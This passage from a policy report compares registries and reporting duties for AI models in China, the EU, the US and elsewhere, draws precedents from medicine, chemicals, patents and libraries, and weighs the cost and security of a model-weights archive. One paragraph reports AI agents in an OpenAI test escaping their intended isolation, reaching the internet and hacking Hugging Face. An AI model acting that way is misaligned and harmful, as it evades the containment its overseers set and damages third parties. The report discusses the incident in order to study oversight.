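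Even so, many products go online without following the rules. In April 2026 the regulator began a campaign against unfiled models and other violations, and officials dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents in the first phase, according to *【ＡＩ】內地整治AI應用亂象行動首階段處置逾1.4萬款違規AI產品*, a report by the Hong Kong financial news service etnet. That total includes not only unfiled models but also products with weak filters or missing labels on AI-generated content. Huawei responded by adding a filing-number check to its app store.

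Police inspections provide better evidence about services that did file. In December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security published results from a year of checks on filed and registered models. More than 60% of the inspected firms had problems with the source, labelling or use of their training data. Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms inspected* adds that more than 200 services had not adopted the country's compulsory cybersecurity scheme, and that one leading developer relied entirely on suppliers to vet and train its data labellers. The police may have picked firms they already suspected, so the rate across the whole register could be lower.

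The cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security concluded that filing is an entry procedure and does not prove that a service is safe. Many firms that build products on a filed model also believe that the model's developer has met the legal requirements for them, according to an account of the findings in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*. In fact, anyone who offers the service to the public has to register it separately. This misunderstanding is likely to arise with any registry of models, since most people use a model through a product with another company's name on it.

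### The European Union's two records

The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems and a separate set of records on general-purpose models. The database would mostly list systems whose uses affect people's rights or their access to services such as healthcare and education. Convergence Analysis, working from a draft, expected it to hold little beyond basic facts and contact details. A frontier model would not itself be listed, though a hospital's triage software built on that model might be.

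The main registration duties for the database have not begun. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force in July 2026, moved the obligations for the Act's listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The obligations for high-risk AI inside products that already have their own safety rules start in August 2028. The amendments also shortened the form for providers whose systems fall in a listed field but who judge for themselves that the risk is not high. These providers must still register, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Without that requirement, a company could disappear from the record simply by deciding that its own system was harmless.

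The rules on general-purpose models are closer to the registry proposals. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, which brings further duties. The Commission is reviewing this higher threshold, which is a tenth of the main one that McKernon and colleagues suggested.

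A developer whose model reaches the systemic-risk level must notify the Commission within two weeks, or before training if it can reasonably foresee the result, according to Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*. Suppose the developer of Alder, the invented model completed on 1 January, started training it the previous September and knew from the start that it would pass 10^25 operations. The developer would have to notify the Commission by September, seven months before paying customers could use Alder. Under the McKernon design, it could wait until just before the launch to do so.

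The developer can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk. The European Commission requires all such filings to go through a confidential platform called EU SEND. Article 52 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The clause sets no deadline for publishing the first list.

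The EU AI Act may not cover models that a company uses only internally. The Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. An American laboratory that trained a model only for its own researchers and never meant to sell it in Europe would probably not have to notify EU authorities.

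Most of the information the EU requires about a model stays in the developer's own files. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and supply it to the authorities on request. It must also give certain information to companies that build on the model and publish a summary of the content used for training. Because no central office has to store thousands of sensitive documents, there is no single store of them that a breach could expose. But officials see the technical documentation only if they ask for it, and they need to know roughly what they are looking for to ask good questions.

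On 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to compel answers, demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August. In some, it asked developers of highly advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks about complying, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

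Thirty missing summaries suggest that many companies will not file until someone presses them to. Publication makes such omissions easier to detect, because anyone can notice that a public document is missing, and copyright holders have good reason to look. Only the AI Office is in a position to notice if a developer leaves something out of its confidential documentation. The Office can test a model itself when a company's answers are inadequate.

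### The United States

The US federal government had a reporting rule for less than fifteen months. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. According to Convergence Analysis, companies had to report their current and planned training of such models, the results of deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, who owned and possessed the weights, and how the weights were protected. Officials would have known where the weights were but would not have held copies.

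No existing model exceeded the threshold when the order was signed, so the rule was written for the next generation. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the voluntary framework of June 2026 did not restore the reporting duty. Because a president can revoke a predecessor's order, anyone who wants a lasting registry has good reason to seek a statute. Even before the repeal, McKernon and colleagues thought existing registries and reporting duties gave governments too little information about the capabilities, design, computing power and security of frontier models.

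The most important American rule now in force is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers of models above it must publish a report on each new model when they release it. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and send the Office summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally.

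SB 53 works much like a legal requirement to write system cards, plus a channel for reporting accidents. It does not set up an official list of models, so anyone who wants to know which frontier models exist has to check each developer's website. The internal-use summaries are unusual because they cover models before public release, including models that are never released.

Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with a dozen co-authors, explains the thinking behind the law. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain the power to check it. The aim is to collect evidence now that can guide stricter or looser rules later, much the same reason that McKernon and colleagues give for a registry. (One of the co-authors, Cuéllar, also helped write the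 first registry proposal of 2023, and has since joined Anthropic, which the law covers.)

It is easier to set up a system that trusts companies' disclosures than one that verifies them. Ziosi et al. want California to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also consider it unsettled which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, well under 1% of what a leading model costs to develop. A large company that follows the law probably does so for its reputation, or because it was already publishing most of the required information.

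New York's RAISE Act follows the pattern of California's law but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and places the responsible office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has adopted a similar framework. As more states pass such laws, each may receive confidential reports that the others cannot see, even when the reports concern the same model.

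Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states exchange these reports over a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would be fast because the platform exists and no legislature would have to act. But each additional office with access to the reports would increase the risk of a leak. The platform would carry documents about models, not model weights.

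Narayan worries most about models the public has never seen. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, with the usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to communicate, reached the internet together and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. China's filing duty starts only when a company offers a service to the public, so it would not have covered the research model. The EU might have received a notification if OpenAI intended to sell the model there. Of these requirements, only California's internal-use summaries are aimed directly at unreleased models, and a summary would have helped only if OpenAI had foreseen this kind of incident.

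The federal bill that Biometric Update reported on would go further than all of these rules by letting officials demand a model's weights for testing. Officials would have to store the weights securely during a test, so the bill would raise some of the same security problems as an archive.

### Registers of government algorithms

Public bodies have also begun to list the algorithms they use. New York City started in 2019, with a register of tools that draw on complex data analysis, support an agency's decisions and have a material effect on the public. Amsterdam and Helsinki followed in 2020 with small public websites. The Netherlands has a voluntary national register, and Canada announced its first federal one in November 2025. These registers contain few if any frontier models, but they show how well organisations maintain their entries when there is no penalty for neglecting them.

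The British register has the clearest record. It began as a voluntary scheme in 2021, and Pi and colleagues found fewer than ten tools on it in 2022. Registration became compulsory for central government departments in February 2024, and by 2025 the register had about eighty records. Making it compulsory helped, even though departments face no penalty for ignoring the rule. Eighty still seems low for a whole central government, but there is no reliable total to compare it with, because the register was partly meant to provide one.

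Existing entries can also become outdated. In 2022 two English police forces published a record of a tool for predicting domestic abuse, including its data sources and 46 risk factors. They promised in the record to produce an impact assessment before the tool went into use. By 2025 the assessment had not appeared, and the forces had put the project on hold. The entry did not mention the pause, which Pi and colleagues learned of only from other sources. A House of Lords committee had recommended regular reviews and some form of penalty in 2022.

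The British record was detailed and public, but it became misleading because nobody had the job of checking it. This suggests a problem for registries that depend on developers to update their own entries. The twice-yearly confirmations that McKernon and colleagues propose would at least show when a developer had stopped replying.

Some critics call public registers "transparency theatre", in which vague entries reassure people without letting them challenge a decision. Pi and colleagues answer that a register of poor entries can still reveal broad patterns, as China's does. That is a fair defence of a register meant for studying an industry, but a weak one if the register is meant to warn officials about a single dangerous model, because the warning depends on that model's entry being accurate.

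### Unofficial records

Private organisations already do part of a registry's work. Epoch AI, a research group, maintains a public database of notable models, with their developers, release dates and estimated training compute. It covers models from any country without needing a law. But it cannot require developers to answer questions, so many of its figures for closed models are outside estimates. Such a database will also miss models that nobody has announced.

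Hugging Face, where developers publish open-weight models and their documentation, is the closest thing to an existing weights archive. But it holds only what people choose to upload, and they can later remove it. It lacks the closed frontier models that a public archive would most need to add. The break-in of July 2026 also shows the risk of storing sealed copies of those models.

The table compares what each record collects and how close it comes to holding weights.

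| Record | What goes into it | When | Who can read it | Treatment of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, algorithm filing | Company details, technical description, self-assessment | Within 10 working days of launch by the text; before launch in practice | Regulators; the public gets a short summary | Not among the materials filed |
| China, generative AI filing | The same kind of material, plus keyword lists, labelling rules and test sets | Before launch | Regulators; the public gets a list of services | Not among the materials filed |
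| EU, high-risk database | Basic facts about systems in listed uses | Main duties from December 2027 | Largely public | None |
| EU, general-purpose models | Notification above 10^25 operations; technical documentation on request | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or before training if foreseeable | AI Office; the public gets a list of models and training-data summaries | Stay with the developer; officials may test the model |
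| US, 2023 executive order | Training plans, security measures, test results | Continuing reports until the repeal in January 2025 | Federal officials | Developers reported who held them and how they protected them |
| California, SB 53 | Safety frameworks, model reports, incidents, internal-use risk summaries | At release for model reports; within 15 days for most incidents | The public for frameworks and model reports; officials for the rest | Large developers describe how they protect unreleased weights |
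| New York, RAISE Act | Safety information and incident reports | From January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | The public for safety frameworks; officials for incidents | Stay with the developer |
| UK, government algorithms | Purpose, data, workings and effects of each tool | No fixed deadline | Anyone | None |
| Epoch AI | Public facts and estimates about notable models | After a model becomes known | Anyone | None |
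| Hugging Face | Model files and documentation that developers upload | Whenever the developer chooses | Anyone, for public models | Stores them, until the developer removes them |

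## How compulsory registries and deposits have worked in other fields

Britain's list of government algorithms went out of date because nobody had the job of checking it. Registers in medicine, chemicals and publishing have existed for much longer, and some work far better than others. The size of the fine for not filing seems to explain little of the difference. People file most reliably when they get something for it, such as a patent or the right to sell a product, or when outsiders would notice if they didn't.

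| Precedent | What people file | Does the keeper get the thing itself? | How long it stays closed | How many comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalTrials.gov (US medical trials) | The trial's design, then summary results | No | One year after completion; up to about three with a permitted delay | Roughly 70–80% of due results arrive eventually, far fewer on time |
| REACH (EU chemicals) | Identity, uses and hazards of a substance | No | Hazards are public; recipes and exact volumes normally stay secret | Most companies file, but many files have gaps |
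| Budapest Treaty (microorganisms in patents) | A living sample and a signed statement | Yes | Until the patent application appears or the patent issues, depending on the country | No rate; an applicant who fails to deposit can lose the patent |
| UK legal deposit (books and digital publications) | A copy of each work | Yes | Open in reading rooms; up to three years' closure for digital works on request | No reliable rate |
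| US copyright registration of software | Up to 50 pages of code, with secrets blacked out | A fragment | Open to inspection after registration | Optional, but American owners need it before they can sue |
| National Software Reference Library (US) | Nothing compulsory | Yes | Originals stay closed; digital fingerprints are public | No duty |
| Software Heritage | Nothing compulsory | Yes | Already public | No duty |
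| Regulation AT (US trading algorithms) | Nothing, unless officials ask | No | Never public | Never took effect |
| UN register of space objects | Launch, orbit and general function | No | Public | Nearly nine in ten objects |
| UN Register of Conventional Arms | Yearly imports and exports of major weapons | No | Public | More than 120 states at the peak, later around half that |
| WHO trial platform | 24 standard facts, through national registries | No | Public | Depends on national rules |

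### A deadline that many medical researchers miss

The United States opened ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000 to help patients find trials of new treatments. A 2007 law also made it a compulsory record of results, because researchers and companies often published successful trials but did not report failed ones. A trial's sponsor (the company, university or agency in charge) registers its design and later posts a summary of the results. Most studies on the site fall outside the law, which does not cover the earliest drug trials or any purely observational research. The law covered under 15% of the studies that began between 2017 and 2023, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025).

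Results are due one year after the last patient's final examination for the trial's main question. A sponsor can postpone this if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved the treatment for any use before that examination. It must certify this and state that it intends to continue development. According to the National Library of Medicine, which runs the site, the results are then due 30 days after certain events, such as approval, and at most two years after the sponsor filed the certificate. If the last examination takes place on 1 March 2024, the ordinary deadline is 1 March 2025, but a sponsor that files its certificate just before then can withhold the results until almost 1 March 2027. The requirement to intend further development is easy to meet, since the sponsor only has to be seeking approval or say that it may seek it later.

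DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked all 4,209 trials they could identify as due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results for 63.8% of all these trials and had met the deadline for 40.9%. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4%. Another 666 trials were past the ordinary deadline but had a certificate of delay, so sponsors could lawfully withhold results for about one in seven of the trials that would otherwise have been due. The on-time rate was no better in 2022.

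More results arrive eventually. The FDA (2026) found that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the law had no results on the site. An independent tracker cited in TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026) puts the missing share at 21.5%. The figures differ partly because it is hard to tell which trials the law covers, and some of the facts needed to decide are in confidential files.

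This also makes the law hard to enforce. The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day, but it must first gather evidence that the law covers that particular trial. The FDA's ClinicalTrials.gov enforcement page lists eight formal notices and no fines. Informal warnings seem to work. In a study of 57 such warnings, reported by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, the missing information arrived in a median of 22 days. In March 2026 the FDA sent similar warnings to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers.

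A legal duty to report results may increase reporting even when it isn't enforced. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that 46% of those universities' trials had results on the site, compared with 77% in an earlier study of trials under federal mandates. The two groups of trials differ in other ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the law.

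Frontier model developers would probably file more reliably than the average medical researcher. DeVito and colleagues found that companies, and sponsors with many trials, were much more likely to report. Tidmarsh, in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, points to large companies' existing regulatory departments. There are also so few frontier developers that one official could telephone them all.

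But a trial ends with a last patient visit, which hospital records can confirm. A model has no such clear end, because its developer can keep fine-tuning it for months and argue that it isn't finished. This is another reason to count a release delay from the first sale, as the sealed archive would. Trial results also differ from models because they are only information about a drug. Publishing them late can harm patients, but publishing them early doesn't give anyone a new weapon, as releasing a model might.

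### Public hazards and secret recipes

Under REACH, the EU's chemicals law, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it before selling it. McKernon and colleagues note that the registration covers the substance's identity, uses and toxic effects, and that the most worrying substances need a separate authorisation.

Under REACH, the European Chemicals Agency always publishes a substance's hazard classification, the results of toxicity tests and the advice on safe use. It publishes other details, such as the general range of tonnage, unless the company gives a good reason for secrecy. It normally keeps the full recipe of a mixture, the exact tonnage and the names of customers confidential, though it can release them in an emergency. Twelve years after a company submits a study summary, other companies may use it in their own registrations without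 paying for it.

More than 20,000 substances are on the EU's chemicals register, so making registration a condition of sale clearly gets companies to file, but it does less to ensure the quality of the files. German government researchers who screened files on the chemicals with the highest volumes judged about a third of them deficient. The EU's chemicals agency originally had to check only 5% of files, and the EU has since raised this to 20%. A model registry with the same condition could get nearly every large developer to file but leave officials unsure how much of each entry to believe.

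An AI registry that divided public from secret information as REACH does would improve on an almost wholly confidential one, because companies would have to justify some of the secrecy. However, REACH always publishes information about hazards, which for AI may be the information that most needs protection. A toxicity result mostly helps people handle a chemical safely, while a model's test results could also help criminals. Chemicals are also easier to test, because a substance has the same properties whoever makes it and laboratories have standard methods for measuring them, while a model's abilities can change with fine-tuning or better tools.

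### A living sample in return for a patent

The nearest working equivalent of a weights archive may be the collections of frozen microbes kept to support patents. Patent law requires inventors to explain an invention well enough for others to repeat it, in return for a period of exclusive rights. WIPO (2015), the UN's intellectual property agency, calls this disclosure part of a social bargain. A written description is often not enough for a newly discovered bacterium, so patent offices may require a living sample. Under the Budapest Treaty of 1977, an inventor deposits one sample with one approved collection, and all member countries accept it.

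The WIPO regulations describe the procedure in detail. The depositor sends the sample with instructions for growing it, storing it and testing whether it is alive. The depositor must also declare any known dangers to health or the environment and promise not to withdraw the sample during the storage period. The collection can refuse an organism that it is technically unable to handle. Otherwise it issues a receipt and checks that the sample is viable. It must keep the sample for at least 30 years, and for at least five years after the latest request for a copy. (WIPO's 2015 article says "up to 30 years", but 30 is the minimum.)

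The rules also cover failures. A collection can be private, but a member state or an intergovernmental patent organisation has to vouch for it. If the collection stops performing its duties, that state or organisation must try to have the samples and records moved to another collection. If a sample dies, BELSPO's *Budapest Treaty Full Text* allows the depositor to replace it, but the depositor must state that the replacement is the same organism. An AI archive would need similar rules for a bankrupt keeper or a corrupted file, although a keeper can check a digital copy far more exactly than a bacterial culture.

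Patent law determines how long the sample stays closed. It becomes available in the United States when the patent issues, and in Europe when the patent office publishes the application, usually 18 months after filing. European applicants can, however, insist that only an independent expert receives the sample until the patent is granted. This European option is close to the sealed archive described earlier, which opens to vetted researchers first and more widely later.

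Patent applicants who fail to make a required deposit can lose the patent, so nobody has to chase them for the sample. AI developers have no such reason to hand over model weights, which they protect by keeping them secret. A patent also continues to protect the inventor after the sample becomes available, typically until 20 years after filing. A developer whose weights became public would have much weaker protection against copying. A government that wanted deposits on these terms would have to offer developers something of comparable value, perhaps access to its market or to public contracts.

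Stolen model weights are also easier to use than a stolen bacterium, which needs a laboratory and someone who can grow it. The weights can run on rented computers the same day. The United States has a much stricter system for the most dangerous organisms and toxins, the Federal Select Agent Program. According to McKernon and colleagues, registered laboratories must disclose who has access, and officials inspect the sites and run background checks on key staff. A store of frontier weights would need precautions closer to these than to those of an ordinary patent collection.

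### Libraries of books and code

France introduced legal deposit, the duty to give a library a copy of each new book, in 1537. British publishers must now send the British Library every printed book within a month of publication, and five other libraries can claim copies. Since 2013 the duty has extended to digital publications, including websites. Each library shows a digital work only on its own premises and to one reader at a time. A publisher can ask the libraries to withhold a digital work for up to three years if access would unreasonably harm its interests. The rate of compliance isn't reliably known, partly because libraries can't easily count the works that publishers fail to deposit.

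This shows that a public institution can hold digital works under seal for a fixed term. But a book is usually on sale by the time the library gets it, so hardly anyone has a reason to steal the library's copy, and a leak would at worst cost the publisher some sales.

In October 2023 a criminal gang broke into the British Library's computer systems, copied about 600 gigabytes of files, many of them containing personal data, and destroyed some of its servers. The copied files were about three-quarters of the size of the Llama 3.1 405B weights. The library still had safe copies of its digital collections, but for months it lacked the systems to let readers use them. An archive of model weights could similarly let thieves take a model before its planned release, or be unable to open it to the public on the promised date.

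American publishers must give the Library of Congress two copies of each work they publish. Valancourt Books, a small print-on-demand publisher in Virginia, refused to supply its books free of charge. In 2023 a federal appeals court agreed that the demand took the company's property without compensation. The publisher got nothing in return, since copyright exists without a deposit. The ruling is another reason to prefer the patent model to a bare demand for copies, whatever courts might eventually decide about model weights.

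US copyright registration has a less demanding rule for software. The owner normally sends the Copyright Office the first 25 and last 25 pages of the source code. If the code contains trade secrets, the owner can black out parts of those pages, as long as less than half is hidden, or send only the first and last ten pages with nothing hidden. These excerpts can help identify a program in a lawsuit, but nobody could preserve or rebuild the program from them. The method would work even worse for AI models, because a reader could learn almost nothing from fifty pages of weights and could not run them.

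A registry could identify a model by a hash, a short string of characters computed from a file's contents, instead of a full copy. The National Software Reference Library, run by the US standards institute NIST, collects bought and donated programs. It keeps the originals locked away and publishes a hash of each file. Police searching a seized computer compare its files with the list, skip the ones that match and examine the rest.

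A model registry could store hashes in the same way. Officials could then tell whether a file on a criminal's server was an exact copy of a registered model, and the public could check that the weights released at the end of a delay were the ones the developer had deposited. But changing a single number in the weights produces a different hash, so a thief could avoid a match with brief fine-tuning. NIST can also buy the software it hashes, while the weights of closed models are not for sale.

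Software Heritage, an archive founded by the French research institute Inria in 2016, preserves source code that is already public. Its programs visit sites such as GitHub and copy whatever is new, and it now holds more than 20 billion distinct files. In 2020, the hosting site Bitbucket deleted projects that used an older system for tracking changes, but Software Heritage had already saved about 250,000 of them. A similar archive would work well for open-weight models, which developers can remove from Hugging Face at any time. It could not preserve closed models, because it would have no power to make developers hand them over. Storing each item would also cost more, because weights are far larger than source files.

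### The trading code that regulators never got

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) supervises the futures markets, where people trade contracts to buy or sell goods and financial assets at a later date. In December 2015 it proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), a set of rules to reduce the risk that faulty algorithms would disrupt these markets. One proposed rule required trading firms to keep a "source code repository" containing all the code they used and a record of who had changed it, when and why. Officials could inspect the repository without a subpoena, as they could ordinary business records.

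Some firms took this to mean that they would have to send their code to a central store. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), a revised proposal, explained that the agency had never intended that. Firms would keep the code for five years, along with logs of what their systems did. The agency could see the code only if its commissioners voted to approve a subpoena or a "special call", a new kind of demand meant for market oversight. Officials might read the code at the firm's offices or on computers with no network connection. A new threshold based on trading volume cut the number of firms covered to about 120.

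Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, supported the proposal and considered the code provisions its most important part. It argued that regulators could not reconstruct a manipulative algorithm from market data alone. MFA, which represents investment funds, accepted a duty to preserve code but objected to the repository.

Most of the other comments on the code rule were hostile. Trading firms regarded the code as valuable property and worried that hackers would steal it from the government. Several people doubted that officials would understand the code, or that they could learn anything from it without the market data and settings of the day. The agency added the logs to address this second point. Firms that used other companies' software objected that they would be responsible for producing code their suppliers had never let them see.

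The most forceful critic was one of the agency's own commissioners. Giancarlo (2016), in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo*, pointed out that the CFTC could already get source code with a subpoena. A special call would need the same vote, so it would be no faster. The main difference was that the owner would lose the chance to challenge the demand. He also noted that the text did not promise offline inspection or the return of the code, and listed recent break-ins at other federal agencies. The United States had just objected to China's demands for American source code, and he warned that foreign governments would copy the rule.

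The CFTC argued that subpoenas are for investigating suspected offences, while officials may also need to examine code after a market disruption in which nobody is a suspect. The distinction is reasonable, but it didn't require removing the owner's right to object. Giancarlo became chairman in 2017, and in 2020, under his successor, the agency voted three to two to drop the whole plan. CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) ruled out any policy of compelling firms to reveal source code without a subpoena. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, reported that Brian Quintenz, who voted with the majority, called the earlier demand "likely unconstitutional". The agency instead proposed broad principles that let exchanges choose their own controls.

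Regulation AT failed even though it did not require firms to deposit anything. An archive of model weights would require much more, from companies with more money to spend on opposing it. But models would be easier to examine than trading code, because officials can test a model by running it, whereas they would have to read the code to learn much from it. A stolen trading algorithm mainly hurts its owner, while a stolen frontier model could hurt many other people. That risk gives governments a stronger reason to examine models, but it also makes storing a second copy more worrying.

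### One world register or many linked ones

A country's rules on models apply only within its borders, so a complete record would need some arrangement between countries. The United Nations has kept a register of space objects since the 1960s, and in 1976 a convention made filing compulsory for the countries that joined it. A country that launches a satellite reports the date and place of launch, the basic orbit and the satellite's general function. Nearly nine in ten of the objects ever launched are on the register, including objects from the United States, Russia and China.

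Such rivals cooperate partly because registration reveals so little. A military satellite's entry may reveal only that it serves the defence ministry. Registration also helps establish which state has legal control of the satellite. And concealing it would achieve little, since other countries can track its launch and orbit by radar. An AI model gives off no comparable signal. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but the photographs don't show what its computers are training.

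The UN Register of Conventional Arms has had more trouble getting governments to report. Since 1992 it has asked them to list their yearly imports and exports of major weapons, such as tanks and warships, but filing is voluntary. Participation peaked at more than 120 states in the early 2000s and had fallen to around half that by the later 2010s. China stopped reporting in the late 1990s in protest at the United States listing its arms sales to Taiwan, and resumed in 2007. The register still captures much of the trade, because a sale that one side leaves out may appear in the other side's report. A registry of AI models would lack this check for models that a company trains and uses itself, since there is no foreign buyer to report them.

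The World Health Organization (WHO) chose to link national and regional registries of medical trials. ClinicalTrials.gov and registries in China, India, Japan, Iran and elsewhere each collect the same 24 basic facts about a trial and pass them to a shared search page. Much of the early pressure to register came from medical journals, whose editors announced in 2004 that they would refuse to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance. Between May and October 2005, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose from 13,153 to 22,714.

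The linked system of trial registries can list the same trial twice if its sponsor registers it in two countries, and the WHO can't punish anyone for failing to report results. But a dispute between governments is less likely to make countries stop contributing records, because each registry also serves its own country's patients, researchers and regulators. The arms register depends on each government deciding every year to report, and many governments have little to gain from doing so.

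Linked national registers therefore look more realistic for AI, and McKernon and colleagues also recommend national registries that follow international standards. China, the EU and California already collect filings for their own reasons, but they don't record the same things. China registers services and algorithms, while the EU's requirements depend on training compute. A shared entry might begin with the developer, the model's name, the date of first public access, a broad range of compute and whether any government has tested the model.

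Governments could also recognise each other's deposits, as they do under the Budapest Treaty. WIPO notes that the treaty spares inventors from making a separate deposit in every country and does not oblige any state to pay contributions or set up a collection. Under a similar arrangement for AI models, an American developer could deposit weights at home and use the receipt to satisfy regulators in Europe. The weights would not have to cross a border until the archive opened. Foreign regulators would have to trust that the keeper held the right file, though a published hash would at least make any later swap detectable.

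Rival powers would need a reason to join. Registration could be made a condition of something developers already want, as in the patent and journal examples. For instance, a registered model might need only one set of safety tests to enter several markets, which would appeal to companies that sell abroad. This would work best for models on public sale, which competitors can already examine. A government has much less reason to report a model that its military or a domestic laboratory uses in secret, and other governments would struggle to prove that the entry was missing.

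## The feasibility of a weights archive in engineering, security and law

Storing a frontier model costs very little. The Chinese company Moonshot AI says on its product site, Kimi (2026), that its largest open-weight model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters. A model of that size takes up about 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, or 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work with weights of about 4 bits each, so the public version needs about 1.5 terabytes.

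Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents archival storage for $0.00099 per gigabyte per month, according to its *Amazon S3 Glacier storage classes*. At that price, storing one 16-bit copy costs about $67 a year, and five copies about $333. Retrieval can take 12 to 48 hours, which hardly matters for a file that nobody will open for a year.

Running the model costs far more than storing it. Moonshot recommends 64 or more specialised processors. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists a group of 72 at $761.90 an hour, which is more than the cost of storing five copies for two years. A year of continuous use would cost $6.7 million at that rate, which is due for revision in October 2026. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists a rate of $8.50 an hour per chip, so 72 chips would cost about $5.4 million a year. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports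 that this rate took effect on 1 October.

An archive would not need to run its models all year, though, or serve thousands of people at once. One server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips has enough memory for Kimi K3's 4-bit weights. AWS rents such a server for $112.32 an hour, so a week of testing would cost about $19,000. The main expense would be paying the people who check, test and guard the deposits.

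### What a usable deposit contains

A deposit that a stranger could still run in ten years would need most of the following.

| Item | Reason to deposit it |
|---|---|
| Weights and a description of their number format | Without the format, nobody can tell where one number ends and the next begins |
| Tokenizer | It converts text into the numbered tokens that the model learned; a different one would produce nonsense |
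| Inference code | A new design may not run on existing programs |
| Conversation format | The model expects messages in a particular layout |
| System prompts and settings | The developer's standing instructions shape every answer |
| Tools and agent software | Many models rely on web search or the ability to run code |
| Filters and backup models | A service may block a request or pass it to another model |
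| Hardware description or an emulator | Future chips may not support the old arithmetic |
| Test questions with recorded outputs | They show whether a rebuilt copy works properly |

The software and tools around a model can greatly affect its performance. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3's output may become highly unstable unless the surrounding software sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it with each new message. A historian using a chat program that does not do this could wrongly conclude that Kimi K3 was a poor model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Kimi K3 scored 43.5% without tools and 56% with them, according to its model card. An archive cannot fully preserve tools such as web search, because it can keep the software that calls a search engine but not the web as it was in 2026.

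An archive that held only a model's weights would also leave out the service's filters. When Moonshot tested Claude Fable 5, a closed model from Anthropic, on one coding benchmark, the service switched to its backup arrangement in 35% of tasks. Fable 5's weights alone would therefore behave differently from the service people used, and would probably be less restricted.

The deposit rule would also have to specify which version of a model must be deposited. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes a 2.4-trillion-parameter model that Alibaba offers both as a service and as a download. The service accepts images and video, while the download accepts only text and can't handle documents as long as the service can. If the law required only "the model", a developer could deposit a reduced version like this and withhold the full one.

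Hardware is probably less of an obstacle than it seems. The chipmaker NVIDIA says that running the Alibaba model takes a data centre's worth of computing and closely matched chips, systems and software. Much of that is for speed, which a historian can do without. Software can convert each 4-bit weight exactly into a wider format that later chips support, though calculations with the weights would still round slightly differently. A slow but readable version of the inference code would probably stay usable for longer than the fast version. If it failed, an emulator could reproduce the old chip's arithmetic on a new one.

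Developers also change their services constantly, often without changing the weights. A workable rule might require them to keep a dated log of every change to prompts, filters and code, and to send the keeper a hash of each new weights file on the day it goes into use. Storage would not limit how many versions the keeper could hold. If a developer replaced a 5.6-terabyte model every week, storing five copies of every version from one year would cost about $17,000 a year. Moving and guarding that many files would be harder, especially if the keeper had no network connection and couriers had to bring each one. Monthly deliveries seem more realistic, with an extra one whenever a new version is clearly more capable. The developer would hold any intermediate versions until the next delivery.

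### Checking that a deposit is the model in service

Suppose the developer of Alder, the invented model from earlier, delivers its weights. The keeper computes the file's hash and compares it with one the developer sent separately. A match shows that the file arrived intact, but not that it contains Alder. The developer could have sent an older model or a file of zeros, and the hashes would still match.

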